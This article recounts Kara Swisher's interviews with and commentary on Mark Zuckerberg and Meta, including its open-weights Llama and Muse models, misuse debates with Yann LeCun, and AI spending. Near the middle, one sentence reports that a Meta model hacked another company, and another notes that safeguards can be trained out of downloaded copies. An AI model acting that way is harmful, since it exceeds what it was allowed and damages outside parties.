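# Kara Swisher on Mark Zuckerberg, Meta and its open-weights AI strategy

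## Swisher's criticism of Zuckerberg before the AI boom

Kara Swisher is an American technology journalist and podcast host who has covered Mark Zuckerberg since the early years of Facebook, the social network he co-founded in 2004. He still runs the company, which took the name Meta in 2021. Meta has since become a large developer of AI, and Swisher has commented on its free release of models, its spending and its chatbots. She formed her view of Zuckerberg before any of these, through two much-discussed interviews, in 2010 and 2018, and many private phone calls.

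Swisher reported for the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal and began covering the internet in the 1990s, when, she says, colleagues compared it to CB radio. In 2003 she and Walt Mossberg, the Journal's technology columnist, started the D: All Things Digital conference, where they interviewed executives on stage. They later founded Recode, a technology news site, and its Code Conference. She later wrote a column for the New York Times. Her main outlets now are two podcasts, the interview show On with Kara Swisher and the twice-weekly Pivot, which she hosts with the marketing professor Scott Galloway. New York magazine distributed both in 2024, according to *Live with Kara Swisher* (Airhart, 2024). The magazine had earlier written on its website that "No journalist may know Zuckerberg better", in the introduction to an interview with her that a blog reposted as *What is The Problem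 with FaceBook?* (2021). The magazine is her business partner, but few reporters have questioned Zuckerberg as often as she has.

Zuckerberg owns Meta shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Swisher has teased him about this. At a City Arts & Lectures event on March 7, 2024, transcribed as *Kara Swisher in the hot seat!* (2024), she recalled that he used to phone her and talk about Facebook as a "community". She would answer, "you do control everything with your stock, right? You can't be fired." She said he talked about the community the way a king talks about his peasants.

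Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertising, which it targets using what it knows about people. In Frontline's *Kara Swisher*, the transcript of her May 23, 2018, interview with the PBS documentary series, Swisher said that Facebook was "always an ad company". She credited Sheryl Sandberg, who arrived from Google in 2008 as chief operating officer, with building the ad business, and bet that she knew more about the ad system than Zuckerberg did. When she interviewed the two executives together in 2008, she was worried about the small companies that ran games and other apps on Facebook, close to its users' data. When Frontline asked how much that had concerned Facebook at the time, she answered "zero".

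### The 2010 interview

By the spring of 2010, Facebook had nearly 500 million users and was facing public criticism over privacy. It had recently introduced "instant personalization", which let partner sites such as the music service Pandora use members' public information unless those members opted out. On June 2, Swisher and Mossberg questioned Zuckerberg, then 26, at their D8 conference in Rancho Palos Verdes, California.

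Mossberg did much of the questioning on privacy and objected to Facebook's default settings. LAist's *Some Say Facebook Could Be in Trouble After Last Night's Interview* quotes him as saying that Facebook left people's information "pretty much visible across the Internet unless they do a bunch of stuff". Zuckerberg answered that such features made the service better. He also said that half of Facebook's users had changed their settings at least once, which he took as a sign that the company was "getting it right" (The Next Web, 2010, citing the live blog). The figure also supports Mossberg's objection, since it means that the other half had kept the defaults.

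Zuckerberg also argued from precedent. About a tenth of users had protested when Facebook launched the News Feed, the running list of friends' posts, but by 2010 it was central to the site. The Mary Sue's *Mark Zuckerberg Defends New Privacy Controls and Facebook Mission at D8* summarized the point. He expected users to come to accept personalization too.

Swisher's best-known question to Zuckerberg that evening was whether the unflattering stories then going around about Facebook's beginnings were accurate. "I did a lot of stupid things," he replied, and he apologized for them, Poletti reported from the room in *Facebook CEO Has a Richard Nixon Moment* (2010). By then sweat was dripping from his face. He took off his hooded sweatshirt, and Swisher found the company's mission printed inside. "Oh my God. It's like a secret cult!" she said, according to HuffPost's *Mark Zuckerberg Sweats In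 Privacy Hot Seat At All Things Digital (VIDEO)* (2010).

Swisher's own account of the interview, given to Frontline eight years later, is kinder than most. Zuckerberg had told the hosts he had the flu, but she thought he was having a panic attack and might faint. She blamed some of his distress on *The Social Network*, the upcoming film about Facebook's founding, and said she had urged him to laugh it off and attend the premiere. The joke about the sweatshirt, which she remembered as being about the Illuminati, was meant to take attention off him. He then finished the interview and, she said, "gave very good answers". Poletti, who was there, had called his answers on privacy "mostly evasive and rambling", and Swisher's colleague John Paczkowski twice wrote in his live blog that Zuckerberg had dodged a question.

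People remembered Zuckerberg's sweating on stage in 2010 better than the privacy questions he faced there. Swisher complained that when he testified to Congress in April 2018, the press mostly wondered whether he would sweat again, so he could succeed just by staying dry. Zuckerberg had predicted on stage in 2010 that people would largely forget the privacy row, and he was mostly right, although the Federal Trade Commission did reach a privacy settlement with Facebook in 2011. Swisher said regulators had a chance to set limits and "blew it" because they did not keep up with what the company did next. She told Frontline that she didn't think the public minded either: "I think people don't care."

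### The 2018 podcast

People did care in 2018, at least for a while, after learning that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and that Russian operatives had used the site to influence the 2016 American election. By then Swisher's complaint had shifted from privacy to responsibility. Zuckerberg had told her in an interview that he did not want to sit at a desk in California deciding what people could post. She recalled answering, "Well, Dr. Frankenstein, you made the monster."

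Zuckerberg came back for a 90-minute conversation on Swisher's podcast Recode Decode, which Recode published on July 18, 2018. She asked why Facebook would not take down Infowars, a site that had spread the claim that the 2012 massacre of schoolchildren at Sandy Hook never happened. He said Facebook removed posts that would lead to "real physical harm" or that attacked individuals, a rule quoted in The Forward's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That Holocaust Denial Is A Freedom Of Speech Issue*. Beyond that, he said, there was broad debate.

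"'Sandy Hook didn't happen' is not a debate. It is false," Swisher said, according to the transcript JOE.ie printed, and she asked Zuckerberg whether he couldn't just take it down. Zuckerberg agreed that it was false, and said Facebook would act if someone harassed a victim's family. He then brought up Holocaust denial, which she had not asked about. He said that he was Jewish and found it deeply offensive, but would leave it up because "there are things that different people get wrong" and he did not think they were "intentionally getting it wrong".

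"In the case of the Holocaust deniers, they might be, but go ahead," Swisher said.

Zuckerberg said it was hard to know anyone's intent and that he also got things wrong in public. He said Facebook would not ban people for being wrong, even repeatedly, but could show their posts to fewer people. Swisher asked whether this differed from its approach in Myanmar, where the company removed false posts outright, and he said it did.

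Swisher's brief interruption exposed a weakness in Zuckerberg's argument. He had just said that Holocaust deniers were making an honest mistake, but nobody can say that if nobody can tell what a denier intends. Jenny Singer made the same point in The Forward, asking why he was so committed to the idea that deniers were confused and not antisemitic. That evening Zuckerberg emailed Recode to say that he "absolutely didn't intend to defend the intent" of people who deny the Holocaust, but the email did not change Facebook's rule. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, responded that Facebook had a "moral and ethical obligation" to keep such material off its site, AP reported.

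Facebook later changed its position on both examples. It reversed its stance on Infowars, as The Verge's *Best of* (2018) notes in its reissue of the episode, and it banned Holocaust denial in October 2020. Swisher had asked about a particular falsehood that hurt particular families, rather than arguing for a general theory of speech, and the company eventually adopted something close to her position.

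Another exchange in the same interview got less attention but bears more directly on how Meta is run, because Zuckerberg's voting power meant nobody else could fire him. Swisher asked who was to blame for Cambridge Analytica. Zuckerberg blamed himself because he had built the platform, and said that "if someone's going to get fired for this, it should be me." Asked whether he would fire himself, he replied, "Not on this podcast right now," according to CNET's *Zuckerberg*.

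A few weeks later she wrote in the New York Times that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had become "the digital arms dealers of the modern age".

### Her judgment of him

Swisher's language about Facebook can be violent, but she has said fairly consistently that she does not consider Zuckerberg a villain. In May 2018, Frontline asked her what it had been like to watch Facebook respond to the revelations about the 2016 election. She said the company's leaders did not seem to know what had happened on their own site. It was "not true" that they were malevolent, she said, and they were not incompetent either, so she thought they "just weren't paying attention". At the end of the interview she compared them to the rich couple in *The Great Gatsby* who smash things up and leave others to clean up the mess, then qualified the comparison: "I think they do care actually, but they're careless."

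Swisher said of Zuckerberg, "I think he didn't understand what he had built or didn't care to understand." She called him thoughtful and "a learning organism", but said Facebook had grown beyond his ability to oversee it. As an example, she described a meeting about Facebook Live, the company's video broadcasting tool, where she asked the product staff what they would do "when someone kills someone" on it. They told her she was being negative. She was harsher about Zuckerberg's statement, just after the election, that Facebook had not affected the result. She said that if she had been interviewing him, she would have told him it was a lie, though possibly one he was telling himself.

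Swisher did not think Zuckerberg's good intentions excused him. "I like Mark. I think he really does mean well," she told Frontline, then added, "That doesn't matter." She said carelessness and malice probably lead to the same result. She wanted someone outside the company to set limits. She thought governments nearly always overregulate, but that technology companies had become so much like nation-states that they needed some guardrails anyway.

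Swisher's memoir, *Burn Book: A Tech Love Story*, came out in February 2024 and opens with the line "So it was capitalism after all." In interviews around its release, she expressed the same view of Zuckerberg, if anything more gently. She told Semafor (2024), in an interview published on March 3, that she had wondered for a time whether the investor Marc Andreessen had passed on his dislike of the press to Zuckerberg, but had decided he hadn't. "I hate to say this, but he's kind of a nice guy," she said of Zuckerberg. She said nothing as friendly about Andreessen or Elon Musk in that interview.

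Swisher extended the book's argument to AI. She told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by KQED, that the lesson she hoped readers would take from the book was "Don't get fooled a second time." She was talking about the whole industry, and about governments that had failed to hold it accountable over social media. At the March 7 event she called AI a bigger shift than the smartphone and probably comparable to the creation of the internet. She quoted the French theorist Paul Virilio, "when you invent the ship, you invent the shipwreck", and said that the last era had produced too many shipwrecks. But she did not side with those who wanted AI stopped. When someone told her during the 2023 fight over control of OpenAI that humanity was doomed unless she helped to stop its chief executive, Sam Altman, she thought it sounded like the plot of *The Terminator*. She feared a few companies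 holding the technology "without any guardrails".

Altman interviewed her that night. She told him that he was very good at being honest about what he was making, and that she enjoyed talking to him. Scenes like this explain the old complaint that Swisher has been too close to the people she covers. City Arts & Lectures introduced her as having a reputation as "a Silicon Valley insider", but added that she was "anything but gentle" with her subjects. Her own stories support the complaint. She advised Zuckerberg on handling a hostile film, and during the Russia affair she told a senior Facebook executive to stop releasing figures that would later make the company look like a liar.

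Swisher tells people who say she should have seen through Musk sooner that he was different then, with only "flashes of problems". Speaking to Frontline about the press's habit of treating founders such as Steve Jobs as gods, she conceded that "we could all be accused of doing that" and said that being the scold gets exhausting. Her general defence is the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour's phrase "Be truthful, not neutral."

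The defence of Swisher holds up reasonably well in Zuckerberg's case. She raised data and privacy in the 2008 and 2010 interviews, long before it was fashionable, and contradicted him on the record in 2018. Her private warnings to Facebook are harder to assess because she is the main witness to them. Her belief that he means well is also harder to assess, because it rests on years of acquaintance that readers cannot check, and she says that he no longer calls her.

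### What open weights are

*Burn Book* came out when Meta was already giving away its Llama language models, a policy Swisher would discuss later that year with Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights bit by bit until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they determine how it responds to anything a user types. A model has open weights if its developer publishes that file, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it and train it further for a new purpose. Meta calls models like Llama open source, an older term for software whose source code anyone may use, change and share. But Meta publishes the weights without the training data, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot fully inspect or repeat the process that made it. A closed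 model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can refuse a request, change the model or shut off a customer. Zuckerberg has used this as a selling point for open models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he said the supplier of a closed model "can just change the API on you overnight" (an API is the connection through which one program uses another). Because users of an open model have their own copies, a release is also permanent. Meta can take a file off its own site or publish a safer version, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines or restore safeguards that someone has trained out of them.

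## Meta's release of free AI models

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access, but within weeks somebody leaked the whole model online. Meta filed takedown requests, but copies spread and it could not take the model back. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the attempt to keep Llama private "felt a bit like Swiss cheese", according to Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*.

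The company had been cautious because of an earlier embarrassment. In November 2022 its researchers released Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts. It invented citations and described the benefits of eating crushed glass, and they shut it down after three days of criticism. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later.

The leak also showed Meta how many developers wanted a model they could run and alter themselves. A law firm, for instance, could train a version for legal work and own the result. Meta's executives argued for weeks about whether to release the next version of its model. Some asked how Meta would charge for a product that customers were used to getting free, and what would happen if somebody used the model to carry out a string of hacks. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led the research lab, wanted a wide release, and Zuckerberg sided with them. On July 18, 2023, Meta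 released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, though it restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its largest model matched or beat the best closed models on several benchmarks. That month Zuckerberg gave his reasons for releasing the models free in a letter called "Open Source Is the Path Forward". He wrote that open source would spread the benefits of AI and that power would not be "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", a passage quoted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025). He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system again, as it does on Apple and Google, which run the app stores where most people get its apps. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told Goldman that if Meta gave the core technology away, nobody could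 gain a monopoly on it.

Zuckerberg never promised to release every model. In 2024 he said on a podcast that a release might be unsafe if AI's capabilities changed enough. In a July 2025 post about "personal superintelligence", his name for an AI that serves each person's own goals, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

Nine months later Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that it came out on April 8, 2026, and was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the new AI division on which the company had spent billions. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the release a pivot from the earlier strategy. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models,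 according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

On August 10, 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone". Meta had made Glimmer by distillation, training small models on the outputs of a larger one, Muse Spark. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company also said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. It is unclear whether Meta has done so.

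The essay repeats the 2024 letter's warning about concentrated power and adds an argument about American competitiveness. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were publishing models not far behind the best American ones. Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to them and wanted Washington to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete". One hurdle was growing hostility to distillation. The Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Zuckerberg defended "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. That principle would benefit Meta, which was trying to catch up.

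### Swisher's interview with Yann LeCun

Swisher had raised most of the objections to this policy with LeCun in December 2024, when Llama's standing was high. *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source* (Swisher, 2024) is her interview with him before an audience at the Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg Center in Washington. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He had set up Meta's research lab in 2013 on the condition that it published its work. The software-generated transcript does not name the speakers, but only two people were on stage, so the context nearly always shows who is talking.

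Swisher was friendly to LeCun, calling him the most entertaining wonk she had met on social media and reading out his posts attacking Elon Musk. He acknowledged that whether an AI model counts as open source was "complicated", and that Meta kept back most of Llama's training code as well as the data. Clegg, also at Meta, conceded less. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term "open source", had accused the company that October of "polluting" it, and Clegg compared such critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music.

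### Whether Meta was catching up

Swisher told LeCun that one criticism of Meta was "that you were behind and this was your way to get ahead". She presented this as a view she had heard from Meta's competitors. LeCun replied that everyone in the industry except Google builds AI with PyTorch, a free software toolkit that Meta developed and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Without Meta, he said, ChatGPT and its rivals would not exist, or at least not to the same extent. Meta may well deserve credit for PyTorch, but that does not explain why it gave away Llama, and Swisher did not press LeCun on the point.

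The competitors had a point, and Meta's admirers agreed with it. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called the release of Llama "a stroke of genius". She told Goldman that without thousands of outside developers improving its models, Meta would probably have taken much longer to catch up with the leading ones.

Meta's later conduct does not neatly fit the charge that it opened its models only to catch up. A company with that motive would close them once it was ahead, but Meta closed Muse Spark without having taken the lead, and it still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic when it returned to open weights four months later. The technology writer M.G. Siegler offers a more mundane explanation for the retreat, that giving the models away did not pay. He writes that Meta had asked partners to share the cost of developing Llama and none agreed, "Because why pay for the llama when you get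 the model for free?" Llama 4, released in 2025, then disappointed. Zuckerberg later said of its launch, "I think we were off the trajectory that we needed to be on."

LeCun had told Swisher that Meta could afford to be generous. A company might keep its model closed if it thought it was ahead and wanted to make money by selling access, he said, but Meta's AI was part of a set of products "which are all funded by advertising". Zuckerberg also wrote in his 2024 letter that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue. This explains why a free model costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI, but not what Meta gains, which Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, called "the big puzzle".

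The advertising argument also weakens once Meta charges for AI itself. When the company launched its personal agent, also called Muse, in 2026, Zuckerberg said it would be free up to a limit, with a paid subscription for heavy users. He also planned for Meta to eventually take a small cut of the agent's transactions, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*.

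### Misuse and the Chinese military

Swisher then asked about critics who feared that bad actors would use open models for misinformation, cyberwarfare or bioterrorism, and whether Meta had a role in preventing this misuse. LeCun described the internal debate over Llama 2, which he said took two hours a week for several months and involved about 40 people "from Mark Zuckerberg down". He said Meta had restricted the first Llama because the legal position was uncertain and it did not know what people would do with the model. At the time, he had given a blunter reason, which was that people "threw vitriol at our face" after Galactica.

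When Swisher asked why an open model would be safer than a closed one, LeCun said, "Because there are more eyeballs on it." The idea comes from ordinary software, where anyone who can read the code can find a flaw and submit a fix. It applies only partly to AI. Outsiders can test a downloaded model for as long as they like and retrain their own copies to behave better, which is useful to researchers and careful companies. But nobody can find flaws just by reading a model's weights, and a criminal has no reason to install the safer version.

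Swisher raised a Reuters report from November 1, 2024, that China's army had built military AI applications on an early version of Llama. LeCun called it minor and said the researchers could have used one of many excellent Chinese open models. She asked, "So you don't think that's Meta's responsibility?" He said it was, to some extent, and described how Meta's staff attacked their own models before release to find weaknesses. Meta had also given Llama 2 to hackers at the DEF CON security conference and invited them to do something bad with it.

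LeCun's point about substitutes has held up well. A month after the interview, DeepSeek's new model alarmed Silicon Valley, and by the summer of 2026 Zuckerberg was urging Washington to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. An army that can download a good Chinese model loses little if Meta withholds Llama. But the point is weaker as a general defence of Meta, because one company's restraint makes little difference only when others publish models just as good. It would not excuse a company that released a model more dangerous than anything already available. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, worried about this. He told Goldman he was not against open models but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

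LeCun also said Meta was not aware of "anything really bad" that anyone had done with its models in almost two years. The transcript gives Swisher's answer as "Yeah, would be the word I would put that behind", which makes sense only if she said "yet". LeCun replied that something bad would have happened already, which fits that reading. He added that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2, a much weaker early model, for fear that people would flood the internet with disinformation, and that he had made fun of the company for it.

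Swisher's single word was a better guide than LeCun's two years of experience. The models he was describing could not do much damage on their own, so their record is weak evidence about stronger ones. In August 2026 Chan and Ortutay reported that a Meta model had hacked another company. The incident makes it harder to argue that the next model is safe to release because the last one was, though it does not show that publishing weights caused harm, which LeCun had denied.

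### Who controls AI

LeCun's best argument for open weights was political. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If they all came from "three companies on the West Coast of the U.S.", he said, other governments would find it "completely unacceptable", because citizens need a diversity of opinions. Open models would let each country or community adapt an assistant to its own languages and values.

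Swisher also worries about power being concentrated in a few big technology companies, and Airhart reported that she had spoken about it to an audience in Austin two months earlier. But she did not accept that LeCun's plan was solving the problem. He imagined data centers around the world training a common model, each on local material that never had to leave the country. His example was Breton, the language of his father's region of France, which about 30,000 people still speak daily. Breton cultural groups might not want to hand their archives to a Californian company, he said, but they might contribute to a shared system. When Swisher asked who would run it, he replied, "Who writes Linux?", referring to the free operating system that many companies maintain together. He then asked who pays for Wikipedia, and she said she pays $7 a month.

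Swisher then said it felt as if a small number of powers were coming to run everything, and that LeCun's vision was "a lovely one" but was not happening. LeCun answered that it was inevitable.

Swisher was right about the shared model, and LeCun's later account supports her. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun said he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in training a model this way and "that didn't quite fly". He began his own project, Tapestry, after leaving the company. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) had reported in November 2025 that he was planning to go. LeCun had made openness a condition of taking the job. One of his reasons for leaving, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, was talk inside Meta of restricting what researchers could publish.

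LeCun did better on the narrower question of whether open models would survive. Zuckerberg told Stratechery in 2025 that open-source AI was taking off and that it was "not just Llama" any more, because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were publishing models too. Developers could still use those models when Meta kept Muse Spark closed, so the world did not end up with only three suppliers, though Meta deserves less credit for that than LeCun had expected.

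LeCun also misjudged what would threaten open models. He told Swisher that rules on AI research would make open models too risky for any company to distribute. He had lobbied against a California safety bill, SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio supported and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. LeCun had blamed "delusional" think tanks for the fear that AI might destroy humanity, and Swisher said she did not believe Hinton and Bengio were delusional. When he explained that Bengio worried mostly about bad people using AI, she said, "I'm with him." Less than two weeks before the interview came out, a Meta vice president, Manohar Paluri, had said that AI progress "will only happen if we go the open route", as Fortune (2024) reported. Meta retreated from open models in 2026 by its own choice, not because of regulation.

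Zuckerberg still argues against concentration, though more loosely. Promoting the Muse agent after his essay, he called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train advanced models and not release them, although he admitted that not everything Meta does is open source either. But people who use an agent on Meta's servers lack the independence from Meta that holding the weights would give them. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open source is important but said that if everybody used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit.

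In her last question to LeCun, Swisher listed hate, loneliness and harm to girls' self-esteem among the things that had followed the industry's earlier promises, and asked, "Why do I trust you this time?" He answered that he was a scientist, not a billionaire, and might be wrong. He then said that AI had become Facebook's best tool for finding hate speech, so the answer to misuse was for the good guys to have more powerful AI than the bad guys. "I'm worried about the bad guys, but that's a great answer," she said.

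Zuckerberg has since applied the same reasoning to hacking, proposing that everyone should have an AI to protect their own systems. Hacking differs from hate speech because Facebook can apply a better hate-speech filter across its whole site, whereas defending against hackers depends on millions of separate organizations, many of which are slow to fix their systems. Open weights give these organizations and attackers access to the same tools at the same time.

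Swisher and Galloway discussed DeepSeek on Pivot in late January 2025. According to *DeepSeek Shockwaves, Nvidia's Plunge, and Target's DEI Rollback*, a machine-made summary from Deciphr AI, one of them said that open-source models had been "a boon for China for sure in keeping up". The summary does not identify the speaker, so the quote is not evidence of Swisher's view. The sources consulted contain no comment by her on Muse Spark, the 2026 essay or Meta's return to open weights.

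## Meta's AI spending and hiring

In the same December 2024 interview, Swisher asked LeCun whether Meta was spending too much. The company was forecasting capital spending of $38 billion to $40 billion that year, mainly on data centers and their chips. She compared this with more than $51 billion at Google and close to $90 billion at Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had told her the spending was a race to the bottom. Swisher doubted it would produce much to sell. "To get me a smarter assistant doesn't seem to be a great business," she said, though she added that she might be the wrong person to ask because she had once turned down a job at Facebook.

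LeCun called the spending a long-term investment in infrastructure. About 600 million people were using Meta AI, the company's assistant, and he expected a very large number to use such systems daily "within a year or two". More powerful models are more useful but cost more to run, so he expected costs to rise as the models improved and more people used them.

LeCun's answer explains why Meta is spending the money but not how it will earn any from the assistant. A social network can add a user for almost nothing, but an assistant needs new computation for every reply, so 600 million free users are an expense until Meta finds a way to make money from them. LeCun was also an odd advocate for the spending, because he had said earlier in the interview that language models were reaching a ceiling as developers ran out of public text to train them on. He was wrong, and the models have improved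 enormously since. But his view did give Meta more reason to spend on running assistants than on training ever larger models.

Swisher also suspected that Zuckerberg was still motivated by the metaverse, the headset-based virtual world he had named the company after. Meta had just released Motivo, a model for making digital avatars more lifelike, and she said it felt like Zuckerberg trying to make the metaverse "happen again". LeCun partly agreed. Wearing Meta's smart glasses on stage, he said everyone would eventually carry an AI assistant in a pair like them. He said this would be a new computing platform, and "before we used to call this a metaverse".

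So her guess was reasonable at the time, but Meta has since moved money in the other direction. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta said in October 2026 it would shift investment out of Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality division, to help pay for AI.

### The hiring campaign of 2025

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. That price implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, joined Meta as part of the deal, and Zuckerberg put him in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

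Zuckerberg then began recruiting researchers from his competitors, reportedly offering some of them $100 million or more. That June, Altman said Meta had offered his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of that size. He was trying to keep those employees, so he was not a neutral source.

Zuckerberg responded to the fuss over pay by saying that it is small compared with the cost of computing. The figures mostly support this. Fifty packages of $100 million would total $5 billion, while Meta expected capital spending of $70 billion to $72 billion in 2025, according to KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). But including the Scale stake brings the total to about $19 billion, more than a quarter of that year's capital spending. Meta itself told investors that pay, "particularly AI talent", would be the second-largest cause of its rising costs in 2026, as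 quoted in The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

His argument also assumes the bigger expense, computing. If a company is going to spend $70 billion a year on computing, it makes sense to pay whatever it takes for the few people who can use it well. Swisher had asked whether Meta should spend that money on computing at all, when the figure was still $40 billion.

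The sources consulted contain nothing Swisher said on Pivot that summer about the Scale deal or the pay offers. Her closest comment on the competition for staff was in a Wired interview, where she said she would rather work for Altman than for Zuckerberg. This may be relevant to why Meta needed to pay so much, but it is only one person's preference.

### The metaverse comparison

Swisher said more at the end of the year, when Bob Safian asked her on his podcast Rapid Response to rate Zuckerberg's 2025. In Masters of Scale's *Kara Swisher takes on big tech* (2025), she first shrugged off Zuckerberg's courtship of Donald Trump, saying "He was never nice," though less than two years earlier she had told Semafor that he was kind of a nice guy. She then praised his advertising business, Instagram and Threads, but said she had never seen anyone make so many mistakes.

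The mistake she meant was the metaverse, on which she said he had spent about $75 billion. She objected less to the failure than to the lack of consequences for him. She said he could lose that much, "declare victory" and move on, and that apparently nobody around him had asked what he was doing. She added, "I don't think he's going to be as successful in AI as people think," but did not say how successful people thought he would be, so the prediction is hard to check.

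Swisher's doubts about Meta were mostly about Zuckerberg, since in the same conversation she was fairly relaxed about the industry's AI spending. She would not quite call it a bubble, because people were buying the products, though she wondered whether companies were spending too far ahead of demand. She pointed out that Amazon had taken years to become a good business, and she expected AI to produce one or two big winners too.

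She returned to the metaverse in March 2026, in Pivot's *Trump Bullies Allies, Powell Stays Put, and Kalshi Faces Criminal Charges* (2026). She told listeners that Meta was closing the virtual reality version of Horizon Worlds, its social network for avatars, after spending more than $70 billion, and that it had never drawn more than a couple of hundred thousand users a month. She was astonished that Meta was doing so well elsewhere that the loss "doesn't matter". "Mark. You were wrong. Scott was right," she concluded. Galloway criticized the spending more harshly. He also recorded an addition after the show because Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had denied that the company was ending virtual reality support for Horizon Worlds, but Galloway did not believe the product would last. The $70 billion is close to the accumulated losses of Reality Labs as a whole, which also makes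 the smart glasses, so Horizon Worlds accounts for only part of it.

The metaverse is a poor guide to whether people will want Meta's AI. Hardly anyone visited Horizon Worlds, whereas hundreds of millions of people were using Meta AI before the hiring campaign began. A data center also keeps some of its value if a product fails, because Meta can use it to choose which posts and advertisements to show. That use may already be earning Meta the best return on its AI spending. After Meta's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of 2025, Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, told KPRC it was clear that AI was working in the company's ad products. Better advertising might satisfy shareholders, but it would be a strange reason to build "personal superintelligence". Swisher had already told LeCun that Meta needed a bigger goal.

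In an October interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), published as *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg described committing $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before anyone had seen the models that Wang's group was building. He recalled asking Wang, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" Swisher thought nobody had asked roughly this question about the metaverse. This time Zuckerberg had to ask it himself, and he asked the man he had hired to build the models. Because he controlled a majority of Meta's votes, he did not have to persuade anyone else.

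### Results by October 2026

Meta's capital spending has grown well beyond the figure Swisher thought might be too high. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Meta first forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, then raised this in April to between $125 billion and $145 billion. By October the range was $135 billion to $145 billion. The midpoint of that range is about double Meta's forecast for 2025 and three and a half times its forecast for 2024.

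In May 2026 Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams, partly to fund the new infrastructure. On July 2 Zuckerberg told a staff meeting that the reorganization had not been as "clean" as it could have been and that bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", according to a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*.

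Zuckerberg's remark was about the restructuring, not an admission that the AI spending had failed. Executives had planned the restructuring early in the year, when they were "super optimistic" about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. The agents then improved more slowly than they expected. Zuckerberg expected the company's AI investments to bring more significant benefits within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027.

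Meta launched its own agent, Muse, at about the start of that period. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) dates the launch to August. On October 21 Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reports that they did so in a month and a half, which would put the launch in early September.

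Muse is close to the smarter assistant that Swisher doubted anyone could build a great business on. Wang told Cheeky Pint that his agent buys him obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg's agent watches him through cameras in his gym and coaches him between rounds of mixed martial arts. Both men are very rich, but 10 million accounts in so short a time suggest that many other people are at least curious. That figure does not show how many of them came back after the first week or how many pay.

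Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. He also plans to make the agent use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and hopes for large profits within several years, according to the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网 in *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). The agent is presumably expensive to run now if it needs a tenfold improvement.

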